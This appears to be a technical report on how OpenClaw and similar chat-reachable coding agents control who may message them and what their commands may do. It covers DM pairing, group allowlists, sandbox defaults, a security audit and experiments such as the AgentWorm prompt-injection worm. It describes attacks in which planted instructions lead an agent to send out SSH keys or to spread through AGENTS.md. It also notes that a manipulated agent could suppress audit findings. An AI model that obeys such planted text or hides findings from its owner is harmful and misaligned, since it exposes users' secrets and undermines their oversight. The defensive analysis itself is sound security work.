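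The guarantee covers exec and the file tools, but some other routes remain open unless the administrator closes them:

- OpenClaw's Code Mode, in its default form, runs the model's code inside the gateway process.
- Claude Code and similar command-line backends run their own tools on the gateway's host.
- Cloud workers receive the agent's shared GitHub identity.
- A role that can view other people's sessions can read their complete transcripts, including the output of commands.

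Roles also apply only to verified profiles and to chat accounts that an administrator has linked to those profiles. A stranger writing from an unlinked WhatsApp account presumably has no role, so the ordinary sandbox mode has to contain that session.

### Do text rules only express intent?

A common view is that operators can use text rules to state what they want, but only isolation limits what a command can do. OpenClaw comes close to this view when it leaves control of side effects to the sandbox. The `npm test` entry supports the view because it matches the developer's intention perfectly but doesn't limit what the tests can delete.

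Checking a command's text can work for simple programs. When OpenClaw allows `wc` to run only on text that it receives from another command, and passes its arguments literally, the rule limits the effect because `wc` can't do much else. The check has to describe the command that actually runs, and OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* records a mismatch in OpenClaw involving wrapper programs, which release 2026.2.23 fixed. But a coding agent spends much of its time using programs that run other people's code, such as Python, npm or make. For these, even a perfect reading of the text is little help in deciding whether to approve the command.

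Isolation has the opposite weakness, because it permits unwanted uses of allowed access along with wanted ones. A proxy that allows access to GitHub may let through a push that publishes the developer's private code. Someone who reads the command can refuse it, which blocks the push as surely as a missing network connection would.

For the developer, this suggests running the tests in a container without approval prompts, since the text of a test command reveals little and the container limits the damage. She can then concentrate on the few commands that have to act outside the container, such as a deployment or a push, whose text usually shows what they could affect.

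## Who may message the agent by default?

The DM policy applies before the model reads a message, and tool policies and exec approvals matter only after that. When a stranger asks the developer's agent over WhatsApp what is in the developer's documents folder, the gateway checks the sender against a list before it assembles any input for the model. Under OpenClaw's default policy, the stranger gets a short code in reply, and the question doesn't reach the model.

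She could instead add a line to the system prompt telling the model to obey only her, but the stranger could word his message to get around it. The gateway checks an identifier that the chat platform supplies separately from the message, so his wording doesn't affect the result. Checking before the model runs also keeps the stranger's text out of the session's history, where the model would read it again with later requests, and saves the cost of a model call.

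Hermes Agent, another open source agent that people can reach by chat, uses the same order. According to its developer, Nous Research, a Discord message first goes through authorization and then a mention check. Hermes loads the transcript and runs the model only after both checks.

### The four DM policies

The setting `dmPolicy` takes one of four values, and an operator can choose a different one for each chat app:

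| Policy | Whose messages reach the agent | What a stranger experiences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `pairing` (default) | People on the allowlist and people the operator has approved | A reply with a code, then silence |
| `allowlist` | People on the allowlist | Silence |
| `open` | Everyone, if the allowlist contains `"*"` | A normal answer |
| `disabled` | Nobody, including the operator | Silence |

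`pairing` and `allowlist` both keep strangers away from the model, but a pairing reply reveals that an agent is listening and gives the stranger a way to ask for access. This can be awkward on WhatsApp, where OpenClaw uses the operator's own account instead of a separate bot account. If the developer connects her personal number, a courier who texts her about a parcel will presumably get a pairing code. She can avoid this by giving the agent a second number, or by using `allowlist` if she already knows the number of everyone who should have access.

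OpenClaw makes it hard to choose `open` by accident. If a configuration sets `open` but lists particular senders, OpenClaw admits only those senders. To admit everyone, the operator must add `"*"` to the allowlist. OpenClaw also uses that list to decide who may send slash commands, which control the agent directly, so `"*"` opens most of these commands to everyone on that chat app unless the operator writes a separate list for commands.

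### A pairing request from first message to approval

Suppose a client writes to the agent for the first time. OpenClaw's *Pairing* described the process in autumn 2026:

1. The gateway doesn't find the client's number among the permitted senders. It creates a request and replies with an eight-character code.
2. If he writes again, he gets no further reply while the request is pending. The code expires after an hour, and his next message then starts a new request.
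3. The developer sees the request in OpenClaw's browser interface or by running `openclaw pairing list whatsapp`.
4. She approves it in the browser or with `openclaw pairing approve whatsapp <code>`. The gateway adds the client to its approved senders, and his later messages reach the agent. The one-hour limit applies to the request and not to the approval.

Each account on a chat app can have three pending requests, and OpenClaw ignores any more until one expires or the operator approves one. In May, OpenClaw still described the cap as three per channel (its word for a connected chat app). The cap protects the developer from a flood of requests, but three strangers can fill it and block her client for an hour. She can avoid this by adding his number to the allowlist.

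OpenClaw now stores requests and approvals in a database, `~/.openclaw/state/openclaw.sqlite`. Older releases used JSON files under `~/.openclaw/credentials`, which the current gateway ignores until the operator runs `openclaw doctor --fix` to import them. After an upgrade, people she approved long ago may receive a code again, which is inconvenient but safe. Trying to withdraw someone's access by editing an old file would be worse, because the edit would not change the database.

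OpenClaw also uses the word "pairing" for connecting phones and other devices to the gateway. A DM pairing code has no effect until the operator approves it, but a device setup code works like a password for ten minutes and, over a secure connection, gives a phone full administrative access by default. An operator who confused the two and sent a client a setup code would be offering the client control of the gateway.

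### Why the wrong approval is likelier than a guessed code

OpenClaw's pairing codes consist of uppercase letters and digits, without the easily confused 0, O, 1 and I. The documentation of SimpleClaw, a similar project with the same code format, gives the character set as A–Z and 2–9 with those exclusions, which leaves 24 letters and 8 digits. If OpenClaw draws on all 32 symbols, the number of possible codes is:

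```text
32^8 = 2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776
```

With three requests pending, a random code would match one of them about once in 366 billion tries. An attacker has no reason to guess anyway, because the gateway has already sent him his own code, which somebody with administrative access has to approve.

The protection therefore depends on the developer's judgement about who sent the request. For example, she may be expecting a message from a client called Martin when a request arrives from an unfamiliar number with Martin's name on it. The browser interface shows her the sender's ID and any other details the chat app supplies, but most people don't know their clients' numbers by heart, and she can approve the request with a click. Dismissing a request doesn't block the sender, so he can ask again, up to about 24 times a day if she lets each request expire.

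The code is useful here if she uses it to match a request to a person. She can phone Martin on a number she already has and ask him to read out the code he received. An impostor's request has a different code, so she won't approve it by mistake. A code emailed by "Martin" is much weaker evidence, because the impostor could have sent the email too.

The first approval can also make the sender OpenClaw's command owner, a role with reserved powers to change the configuration, export sessions, restart the gateway and approve shell commands. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing CLI*, this happens if no command owner exists when the operator approves a code on the command line. OpenClaw has done this since release 2026.4.29. Later approvals never add or replace an owner.

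This is convenient if the developer approves herself first. But if she adds her own number to the allowlist by hand, she doesn't become the owner. If the first code she then approves is Martin's, he becomes the owner and can approve commands on her computer. The browser interface avoids this problem by offering ownership as a separate checkbox. On the command line, an operator can name the owner during `openclaw channels add`, before approving anyone else.

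### Groups, senders and mentions

According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, OpenClaw checks a group message in a fixed order, starting with the group policy, which can be `open`, `disabled` or `allowlist`. Under `allowlist`, the default, the gateway then checks whether the operator has listed the group and the sender. Finally, it applies the mention requirement, under which the agent responds only if somebody addresses it. If the allowlist is empty, OpenClaw blocks every group message.

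In release 2026.1.10, OpenClaw by default let anyone in a group trigger the agent by mentioning it. Clawdbot's *Groups* shows the stricter `allowlist` as the default in the next release, 2026.1.11-1.

Suppose the developer wants the agent to take orders in her team's group only from herself and one colleague, Ana:

```json5
{
  accessGroups: {
    leads: {
      type: "message.senders",
      members: { whatsapp: ["+15550100001", "+15550100002"] },
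    },
  },
  channels: {
    whatsapp: {
      dmPolicy: "pairing",
      groupPolicy: "allowlist",
      groupAllowFrom: ["accessGroup:leads"],
      groups: { "123@g.us": { requireMention: true } },
    },
  },
}
```

The access group is a named set of senders that she can reuse for other chat apps. Ben is another colleague in the group, and she has approved Martin for direct messages.

| Message | Result | Reason |
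| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana: "@openclaw run the tests" | The agent acts | The group and the sender are on the lists, and she mentions the agent |
| Ana: "the tests are failing again" | OpenClaw keeps it as context | No mention |
| Ben: "@openclaw run the tests" | Blocked | Ben isn't on the sender list |
| Ben quotes the agent's last message and adds "do that again" | Blocked | The quote counts as a mention but doesn't replace sender permission |
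| Martin adds the agent to his company's group and mentions it | Blocked | The group isn't on the list |

The gateway applies approvals from pairing only to direct messages, and groups have their own lists. This separation makes sense because everyone in a group sees the agent's answers. The developer may be happy for Martin to ask about his invoice privately but not want the agent to discuss it in front of 20 of Martin's colleagues.

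The separation is weaker for senders she lists by hand. If she sets no `groupAllowFrom`, OpenClaw falls back, on WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and several other apps, on the configuration's `allowFrom` list, which also governs direct messages. If she had typed Martin's number into that list instead of approving his code, he could give the agent orders in any group she permits.

OpenClaw considers `open` a normal group policy for a private room of people who trust one another. This is reasonable when the operator sets it, but on many apps a group's administrators can later add people without asking her. Under `open`, each newcomer could use the agent without her approval, whereas a sender list doesn't change when people join the group.

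The mention requirement mainly keeps the agent from treating ordinary conversation as instructions. It offers little security, because anyone on the sender list can type the agent's name. On Telegram, Discord and Slack, a reply to the agent also counts as a mention, and on Slack so does a later message in a thread the agent has joined. If the operator sets no mention patterns, OpenClaw derives them from the agent's name and emoji, so an agent called Max may respond when people talk about a colleague called Max.

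### How OpenClaw recognises a sender

Chat platforms usually give each account a permanent identifier and let its owner choose a display name. Only the identifier is suitable for an allowlist, but names are easier to read and type, and OpenClaw used to accept them on many apps. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, of which 119 concerned the handling of incoming chat messages. It examines 35 of those 119 closely, and 13 of them report flaws that let someone past an allowlist because OpenClaw matched a name that users could change.

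Name matching had been a deliberate feature. The project's automated Telegram tests checked that a username on the list let its holder in, and the fix reversed that test's expected result. Telegram usernames are especially unsuitable for this because an owner can give one up and someone else can claim it.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to the way OpenClaw grew, with separate code checking identity for each chat app. They argue that one shared function would have prevented all 13 flaws. It would at least have given reviewers a single place to look, although a mistake there would have affected every app. Later advisories support their diagnosis. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) records the same flaw on Slack, fixed in release 2026.5.3, and NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) records it on Discord, fixed in 2026.5.7. GitLab's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026) describes a variant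 in which OpenClaw simplified Discord names before comparing them, so two different names could match the same entry.

OpenClaw now matches identifiers by default. An operator can restore name matching with the `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` setting, which OpenClaw listed for eight chat apps in May 2026. On Telegram, only numeric IDs work in sender lists, and `openclaw doctor --fix` replaces old usernames with the matching numbers. The operator should check the result, because if someone else has since taken a username, the number will be the new holder's.

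Even a permanent identifier identifies an account, not a person. If a thief takes over Ana's WhatsApp account or picks up her unlocked phone, his messages carry her identifier and pass every check. Phone numbers also aren't permanent, because mobile operators reassign abandoned ones. OpenClaw's *Slack access control* distinguishes identities that Slack has verified from those that an intermediate relay only reports. This helps against forged messages but not against a stolen account.

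The developer's own account is the most valuable one to steal. If she is the command owner and answers approval prompts in WhatsApp, a thief who controls her account can request a command and then approve it. Even if she answers prompts in the browser, the thief could still approve them in the chat, so she would also need to restrict who can approve there. When she learns of a theft, she should remove the account from the allowlist and stop any work in progress, because changing the list affects only new messages.

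### Channels that trust workspace membership

ClickClack, a team chat system that organisations host themselves, has different defaults. OpenClaw's *ClickClack* lists the default `allowFrom` as `["*"]` and the mention requirement as off. Every human member of the workspace can therefore send the agent direct messages, and the agent treats every message they post in a channel as a request.

The reasoning is that the organisation has already decided whom to admit. For a small team whose members all have similar authority, another check would add little. The reasoning is weaker for a workspace that includes contractors, customers or a large staff, because someone allowed to join a chat may not be authorised to run commands on the gateway's host. The operator can replace the wildcard with particular user IDs. Requiring a mention doesn't limit who can use the agent, since every member can still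 mention it.

Even with the wildcard, ClickClack's integration ignores messages from other bots by default. However, an older ClickClack server may not label bots as bots, and the integration then accepts their messages as if people had written them.

Slack has the stricter defaults for people, with pairing for direct messages and a mention requirement in channels. But OpenClaw accepts messages from other Slack bots by default if the sending bot is on the room's user list or an owner listed in `allowFrom` is a member of the room. It drops the bot's message if it can't check the membership. The usual mention rules also apply. This is useful for letting an alert bot ask the agent to investigate a failed build without anyone's help. But a bot that reposts customers' enquiries might bring in requests from people who have no access to Slack, so an operator with such a bot should set `allowBots`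 to `false`.

### Whose text the model reads

Sender lists restrict who can trigger the agent, but not whose text the model then receives. When the developer replies to a message and asks the agent to explain it, the gateway can include the quoted message, the earlier conversation and details of anything forwarded. Some of that text may come from people she never allowed to trigger the agent.

The `contextVisibility` setting controls this extra text. In the team's group, Ben isn't on the sender list. Suppose the developer replies to an error log that he posted and asks the agent what it means:

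| Text | `all` (default) | `allowlist` | `allowlist_quote` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's earlier messages | Included | Included | Included |
| Ben's error log, which the developer quotes | Included | Left out | Included |
| Ben's other messages | Included | Left out | Left out |

By default, the model gets the same conversation that the people in it see. With `allowlist`, it would get her question about the log without the log itself. `allowlist_quote` seems the best choice for most mixed groups, because it includes the message of Ben's that she deliberately pointed to and leaves out the rest of his text.

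The setting checks only who posted a message, so if Ana is on the list and pastes a log from a stranger, the log gets through in every mode. The setting also covers only context from the chat app, so instructions planted in a web page or a repository's documentation can still reach the agent. It doesn't change which tools are available, because OpenClaw still decides that by who made the request.

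In April 2026, OpenClaw described the filter's three modes as planned and warned that chat apps differed in how they handled quoted text. By October, 11 apps applied the setting, including WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram and Discord. If a report shows only that the model can see an unlisted person's quoted text, OpenClaw treats it as a suggestion for hardening, not as a security flaw.

### Defaults in Hermes and Claude Tag

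Hermes handles unknown senders much as OpenClaw does. According to an April 2026 copy of its documentation, Hermes answers an unauthorized direct message with an eight-character code by default. The owner approves the code on the command line, and the approval is permanent. The owner can instead have Hermes ignore unknown senders on one or all chat apps, which corresponds to OpenClaw's `allowlist` policy.

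Hermes and OpenClaw differ in how an operator opens the agent to everybody. According to a June copy of the Hermes documentation hosted by Gormes, Hermes first checks a setting that admits everyone on one chat app, then the pairing approvals, the allowlists and a setting that admits everyone everywhere. If none of these applies, it refuses the sender. A single forgotten setting such as `DISCORD_ALLOW_ALL_USERS=true` therefore admits everyone on Discord, whatever the allowlists contain, whereas OpenClaw requires both the `open` policy and a `"*"` in the list. The Hermes checks also include no separate step for groups, which suggests that someone the owner approves by code may use the agent in shared channels too.

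According to OpenClaw's August 2026 comparison, which is based on Hermes's source code, Hermes trusts all authorized callers within one chat integration equally, much as OpenClaw does with people who share an agent.

Anthropic's Claude Tag, which puts Claude into Slack channels, starts from workspace trust, as ClickClack does. According to Anthropic, anyone in a channel where an organisation has added the app can address Claude by default, and an administrator can restrict this to members of the company's Claude organisation. Claude always responds when mentioned, but it may also reply to other messages if it judges a reply warranted. OpenClaw's mention requirement is a fixed rule that the gateway applies before the model runs. In Claude Tag, the model helps decide whether to respond to a message that doesn't mention it, so text in that message can influence the decision.

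## Which protections are on after installation, and what does hardening change?

By default, OpenClaw strictly limits who may message the agent but puts almost no limits on what the agent's commands may do. The table compares the defaults in OpenClaw's documentation from two periods of 2026.

| Setting | May to July | September to November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connections to the gateway | From the host only | The same, except that container images also accept outside connections |
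| Direct messages from strangers | Pairing | Pairing on most chat apps |
| Group messages | Allowlist | Allowlist, usually with a mention requirement |
| Histories of direct messages | Command-line setup separates senders | One shared history |
| Sandbox | Off | Apparently still off |
| Commands on the host | All run, without prompts | The same |
| A prompt that nobody answers | `full`, which adds no restriction | OpenClaw refuses the command |

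Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the project's announcements, lists no new configuration options for release 2026.11.3 of 10 November. On 25 November, OpenClaw still documented `full` as the default for host commands, with prompts off, a combination it calls "YOLO mode". The sandbox default is a little less certain. OpenClaw stated in July that sandboxing was off by default, and in September it still told operators to add a sandbox for safer tool execution.

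Two other defaults have become looser. OpenClaw's *Release notes* warn that agents with session tools can now read and search other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts, unless the operator has set limits. The `apply_patch` tool can now also write outside the workspace by default, a setting OpenClaw still listed as insecure in May. OpenClaw says this makes the tool consistent with its other file tools, which were already unrestricted.

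OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* describes four modes that an operator can also use to restrict a single session. `read-only` blocks all commands, and `full` leaves file access unrestricted. `guarded` and `workspace` limit file access to the session's own directory, but if a command isn't on the allowlist, `guarded` sends it to a person for approval, while `workspace` sends it to a language model first. A new session without a mode inherits the general settings, so on a fresh installation it has full access.

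### The dispute over unrestricted commands

OpenClaw defends running commands without approval as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator, who owns the computer and could type the same commands herself. In October, OpenClaw told operators who keep its defaults that they "are in good shape".

A sandbox would also get in her way. Her billing tests run with `npm test`, but OpenClaw's default sandbox image doesn't include Node, which npm needs, so her first request would fail. She would have to build a larger image, and the usual npm installation of OpenClaw doesn't include the scripts for building one. If OpenClaw turned the sandbox on by default, many people would presumably turn it off.

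The maintainers' case is reasonably convincing for two of her four situations. Her tests run immediately, although a mistaken deletion would also immediately affect her real files. The stranger gets only a pairing code.

The group is harder to defend. The default blocks it until she adds it to the allowlist. After that, the logs her colleagues paste go to a model that can run any command under her account. In the repository task, no default stops the planted instruction, because the request comes from her and no approval prompt appears. A command on the host can then read her SSH keys and send them anywhere.

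OpenClaw's own May guide warns that prompt injection doesn't require public direct messages. It also advises operators to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later, but the default for shell commands starts with broad access and leaves operators to narrow it.

Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option removes nearly all permission prompts, much as OpenClaw's default does. Anthropic gives stricter advice in *Sandbox environments*, telling users always to run such sessions inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime.

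Criticism from outside the industry focuses on organisations. United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* argues that powerful agents become targets when people deploy them without isolation, and that OpenClaw's shared history exposes one user's conversations, files and keys to another. The lack of isolation also affects a freelancer working alone. Shared history is a problem only after an operator gives someone else access, and OpenClaw already recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust each other.

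The critics have the better argument about coding agents, which routinely read documentation, packages and bug reports written by other people. OpenClaw's own preference for `auto` mode in coding agents also supports the critics' view. The default is defensible for an agent that reads only what its owner writes.

### The hardened configuration, line by line

OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* offered a strict configuration in September 2026. The last column shows which lines add nothing while the others are in place.

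| Line | What it blocks | Work it prevents | Redundant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `gateway.mode: "local"`, `bind: "loopback"` | Connections from other machines | Using the browser interface from another device without a tunnel | No, but usually the default |
| `gateway.auth` with a long token | Clients that don't have the token | Connecting a new client without setting it up | No, but setup normally creates a token |
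| `session.dmScope: "per-channel-peer"` | One sender's messages entering another's history | Continuing a conversation from another chat app | No |
| `tools.profile: "messaging"` | File, command, web and scheduling tools | All coding | Partly, because of the next line |
| `tools.deny` for the automation, runtime and file groups | The same tools, even if somebody widens the profile | All coding and scheduled jobs | Yes, until the profile changes |
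| `tools.deny` for `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send` | Starting or messaging other sessions | Delegating work to a helper session | No, if the profile includes them |
| `tools.fs.workspaceOnly: true` | File tools reaching outside the workspace | Editing projects elsewhere | Yes, there are no file tools left |
| `tools.exec` with `security: "deny"`, `ask: "always"` | Every command on the host | Running tests on the host | Yes, exec is already gone |
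| `tools.elevated.enabled: false` | Commands leaving a sandbox | Deployments that need the host | Yes, there is no exec to elevate |
| `tools.sessions.visibility: "agent"` | Reading other agents' conversations | Looking up another agent's work | No, if there are several agents |
| `tools.agentToAgent.enabled: false` | Ordinary access between agents | Cooperation between agents | Largely, because of the line above |
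| `whatsapp.dmPolicy: "pairing"` | Strangers' messages | Answering new customers immediately | No, but already the default |
| `whatsapp.groups` with `"*"` and `requireMention: true` | Replies to messages that don't address the agent | Joining in a group unprompted | No |

The lines on session visibility and access between agents weren't in the May version. They undo the looser default for reading other agents' conversations.

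With this configuration, the agent can't open the repository or run a command, so the planted line can't make it steal the developer's keys through exec or the file tools. The agent also can't run her billing tests or fix the bug. It becomes a chat assistant, which is suitable for the agent in her colleagues' group but not for her own agent.

OpenClaw suggests restoring tools for trusted agents one at a time. But a global denial overrides any individual agent's permissions, so she first has to move the denials of `group:runtime` and `group:fs` from the global settings to the group's agent. She also needs to add a sandbox for her own agent, which the configuration lacks. She can leave the exec setting at `deny`, which should still refuse commands on the host while letting them run in the container. The line about elevated mode is then no longer redundant, because it prevents the model from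 requesting to run commands outside the container.

Some gaps remain even if she changes nothing:

- The denylist doesn't mention MCP tools, which the `messaging` profile lets in. If she has connected a server that can edit files or deploy code, the hardened agent can still use it.
- `visibility: "agent"` permits access to all of one agent's own sessions. If Martin, her client, messages the same agent as she does, any session-reading tools left in the profile could presumably retrieve her conversation for him, despite the separate histories.
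- The `"*"` in the WhatsApp line admits every group, leaving the sender list as the only restriction on who can give orders there. With Martin's number in `allowFrom`, that would include his company's group.
- The messaging rules cover only WhatsApp. Other chat apps keep their own defaults, including ClickClack's trust in the whole workspace.

OpenClaw also publishes a lighter "secure baseline", which keeps the gateway private and requires pairing and mentions. On an ordinary new installation, it mostly repeats the defaults. Setting them explicitly is useful in case a later release changes them, but the baseline doesn't restrict commands.

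A developer who wants to keep working on the host can instead stop the gateway and run `openclaw exec-policy preset cautious`. The preset works like `ask` mode and refuses a command if nobody answers. She could then refuse the command that sends her keys away, unless she has put the program it uses on the allowlist.

### What the security audit can establish

The command `openclaw security audit` checks for risky settings and combinations of settings. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* lists examples such as open groups combined with powerful tools, exposed network ports, weak passwords and files that other users can read. The audit also flags configurations that look safer than they are, such as a sandbox with its Docker settings filled in but its mode left at `off`, or a denylist that blocks file-changing tools but leaves exec available without a sandbox.

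In OpenClaw's recommended order, operators first deal with anything that has tools and is open to strangers, then with exposure to the public internet, and then with browser control, file permissions, plugins and the choice of model.

The audit reports many more problems than its `--fix` option corrects. In September, `--fix` changed open group policies to allowlists and tightened file permissions, but it didn't turn on the sandbox or require approval for commands. Running it on a new installation would therefore leave the developer exposed to the repository attack.

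The audit warns about `full`, but OpenClaw describes the warning as a comment on the general level of protection, not proof of a fault. An operator who sees only this warning could reasonably take the report as approval, even though the agent may still have unlimited access to her account.

According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the ordinary audit reads configuration and files without loading plugins. The `--deep` option also checks the running gateway and runs any checks that plugins supply. Neither can show that a plugin is trustworthy, that the model won't follow a planted instruction, or that the number the developer approved belongs to Martin.

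The audit also can't check whether her settings are the ones she intended. Release 2026.9.37 fixed a problem in which `openclaw doctor`, the repair command, could fill a deliberately empty group allowlist with fallback senders. An audit might not flag the repaired list, so she should compare her configuration before and after a repair as well as rerun the audit.

An operator can suppress findings she has accepted, and the report then always includes a notice that suppressions are active. OpenClaw requires approval when an agent adds a suppression through a shell command, unless commands already run without approval. Under the default settings, a manipulated agent could therefore hide findings from its owner, with only the notice to alert her.

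### Other products, and what happens without a sandbox

Claude Code also leaves its sandbox off until the user turns it on. In June 2026, a mode chosen in the `/sandbox` panel applied only to the current project, so a developer who turned the sandbox on for one project could then open a public repository without it. She could avoid this by setting `sandbox.enabled` in her user settings.

Codex starts with more isolation. According to slides from UT Austin, a new installation uses its usual offline sandbox by default, with approval on request. NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?* (2026) says NemoClaw creates an OpenShell sandbox and applies its policy during installation. Its default policy tier, Balanced, adds access to several public software sources, including npm and the Python Package Index.

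| Product | Commands after installation | If the sandbox can't start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | On the host, without prompts | Once the operator has enabled it, a missing default image stops the run |
| Claude Code | Outside the sandbox, under permission rules | It shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed |
| Codex | In a sandbox without network access | On some Ubuntu systems, the command fails before the shell starts |
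| OpenShell with NemoClaw | In a sandbox with a network policy | Presumably no agent starts, because setup creates the sandbox first |

If OpenClaw's default image is missing, it stops and gives instructions for building one rather than substituting another. When the sandbox mode is `off`, OpenClaw refuses commands that an operator explicitly sends to a sandbox, but if the operator hasn't chosen where commands should run, the `auto` setting sends them to the host.

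OpenClaw's Docker installation script may fail less safely. According to the copy of the documentation in openskynet, a fork of OpenClaw, the script sets the sandbox mode back to `off` if it can't finish setting up the sandbox. An operator who asked for a sandbox but didn't read the script's output would then have a working agent without one. Running `openclaw sandbox explain` after installation would show that the sandbox is off.

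The Codex entry comes from OpenClaw's June documentation and describes only what happens when Ubuntu blocks the creation of namespaces that the sandbox needs. Codex could respond differently to other failures. An administrator can set `failIfUnavailable` to prevent Claude Code from falling back to running without a sandbox. Developers can add entries to `excludedCommands`, a list of commands that run outside the sandbox, even when an administrator manages the other settings.

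### How people configure these systems

Evidence about how operators configure OpenClaw is poor. SecuraAI's *OpenClaw Hardening Guide* claims that more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed and that 93.4% had authentication bypasses, but gives no source next to the figures. Even an accurate count of exposed gateways would leave out those that accept connections only from their own host, as ordinary installations do by default. It also wouldn't show how many operators use a sandbox or require approval for commands.

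The UT Austin slides suggest a Codex configuration that keeps the sandbox but turns on network access, with a comment that installations fail without it. Students who use it start with a looser setting than the one OpenAI ships, though one course can't show what most users do.

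## How much harm do these controls prevent in tests?

Few experiments have compared these controls with one another. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It describes attacks on OpenClaw release 2026.3.12 using a worm, a prompt injection that makes each agent it reaches pass it on to others. The worm tries to install itself in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that OpenClaw adds to the model's input at the start of every session.

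### A worm against three controls

An attack counted as successful only if it passed three stages. First, the planted text had to end up in the victim's `AGENTS.md`. Then, after a restart, the worm's payload (the actions it carries out once installed) had to leave a marker file on the host. Finally, the agent had to pass the text on when it received a routine message in a new channel.

The researchers tested three controls: an allowlist of six commands that mostly read files (`ls`, `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `wc` and `date`), a disabled shell tool, and a Docker sandbox. They ran nine versions of the attack five times on each of four models (MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5), for 180 trials per condition. The paper reports the allowlist and the disabled shell as one condition because every payload needed a command that both controls block. The figures without controls come from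 an earlier, larger set of trials on the same models.

| Stage | No control | Allowlist or disabled shell | Sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The planted text is in `AGENTS.md` | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| The payload runs | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent passes the text on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

The shell restrictions stopped only the payload, although the last row makes the controls look equally good. The worm still installed itself and spread at nearly the usual rate, because the agent changed `AGENTS.md` with its file tools rather than the shell. If an operator later relaxed the restrictions, the payload could run. Claude Code's command sandbox leaves a similar gap because the built-in file tools run outside it.

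Even the finding that no payloads got through is open to doubt. Zhang and colleagues first say that one of the three payloads works without the shell, so it survives if the operator disables shell access. Later, in their defence section, they say the same payload calls `curl`, a shell program, so the restrictions blocked it. If the first description is right, a slightly different version of the payload might have got through.

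The test also didn't measure theft. If the allowlist includes `cat`, an agent on the host can print a private key as easily as a source file, so the zero result isn't evidence that the developer's SSH keys are protected.

Written instructions were much less effective than the sandbox. General advice to be careful reduced the worm's overall success rate from 65% to 55%. The strictest instructions, which told the model never to follow requests in outside content to change its own workspace files, reduced it to 37%.

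Zhang and colleagues conclude that the sandbox is the only built-in control that breaks the infection cycle. They didn't test a tool policy that denies both exec and the file-changing tools, which should also keep the worm out of `AGENTS.md`. That policy would also stop the agent from fixing bugs, so the sandbox is the better choice for coding.

### Does the sandbox keep every write off the host?

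With only five trials per model and attack version, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For all 180 trials together, the limit is about 1.7%, but it applies only to these nine versions of the attack. The researchers consider five trials enough because they see the result as a "structural guarantee" that files written in the sandbox never reach the host's file system, whatever the model does.

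That is not literally true, because the private workspace that OpenClaw gives the container by default is a directory on the host. The agent's own `AGENTS.md`, the file that matters for the worm, stays unchanged when `workspaceAccess` is `none` or `ro`. Under `rw`, the container can write to the real file, so the worm could presumably install itself and spread much as it did without a sandbox, although its commands would still run inside the container.

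The paper doesn't specify which `workspaceAccess` setting it used, but its results fit `none` or `ro`. A developer can't rely on those results if she chose `rw` so that her agent could edit its usual files, or if she bind-mounts the workspace with write access. On the SSH and OpenShell backends, `workspaceAccess` alone doesn't make files read-only for shell commands.

The paper also says that OpenClaw discards sandboxed changes when the session ends, but the private workspace outlasts the session.

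Zhang and colleagues write that they enabled the sandbox with `tools.sandbox`, but OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* gives the setting as `agents.defaults.sandbox`. `tools.sandbox` holds the tool lists for sessions that already run in a sandbox. The zeros are evidence that the sandbox worked, so this may be only a mistake in the write-up.

The setting's name matters more for the researchers' survey of public OpenClaw configurations on GitHub. They found `tools.sandbox` in none of the 82 files they could parse, and concluded that no observed deployment used the sandbox. A search for that name would miss operators who turned on the sandbox in the documented way. The survey is better evidence about command restrictions, which appeared in 3 of the 82 files, although people who publish their configurations may not be typical. Only 14 of the files the researchers collected came from active deployments.

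### An approval layer on six models

Shan and colleagues built a different kind of control, an approval layer that checks each tool call against an allowlist and a set of suspicious patterns, assesses intent, then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. They ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw using six models, with and without the layer.

The middle columns below give the number of scenarios blocked. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how many of the attacks that got past the model were stopped by the layer.

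| Model | Without the layer | With the layer | Remaining attacks stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 (83.0%) | 43 (91.5%) | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 (68.1%) | 34 (72.3%) | 2 of 15 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 23 (48.9%) | 31 (65.9%) | 8 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 (27.7%) | 15 (31.9%) | 2 of 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 (23.4%) | 12 (25.5%) | 1 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 (17.0%) | 9 (19.1%) | 1 of 39 |

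The choice of model mattered far more than the layer. Across all six models, the layer stopped 18 (about 12%) of the 156 attacks the models had let through.

The layer stopped one attack with DeepSeek and eight with GPT. This is strange, because a filter should recognise a dangerous command whichever model issues it, and DeepSeek, which let nearly everything through, gave it the most to catch. Chance may explain part of the difference. The paper reports no repeated runs, so if a model happened to refuse an attack the second time, that would have counted as a "new block" even if the layer did nothing. The combined rate also can't fall, because it adds new blocks to the original ones and ignores any scenario that went worse with the layer on.

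One scenario closely resembles the developer's repository task. The agent had to summarise a file containing hidden instructions to send environment variables to an outside server. Claude and Qwen refused with and without the approval layer, and GPT's behaviour varied. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek carried out the instructions both times, so the layer failed with the models for which the developer would need it most.

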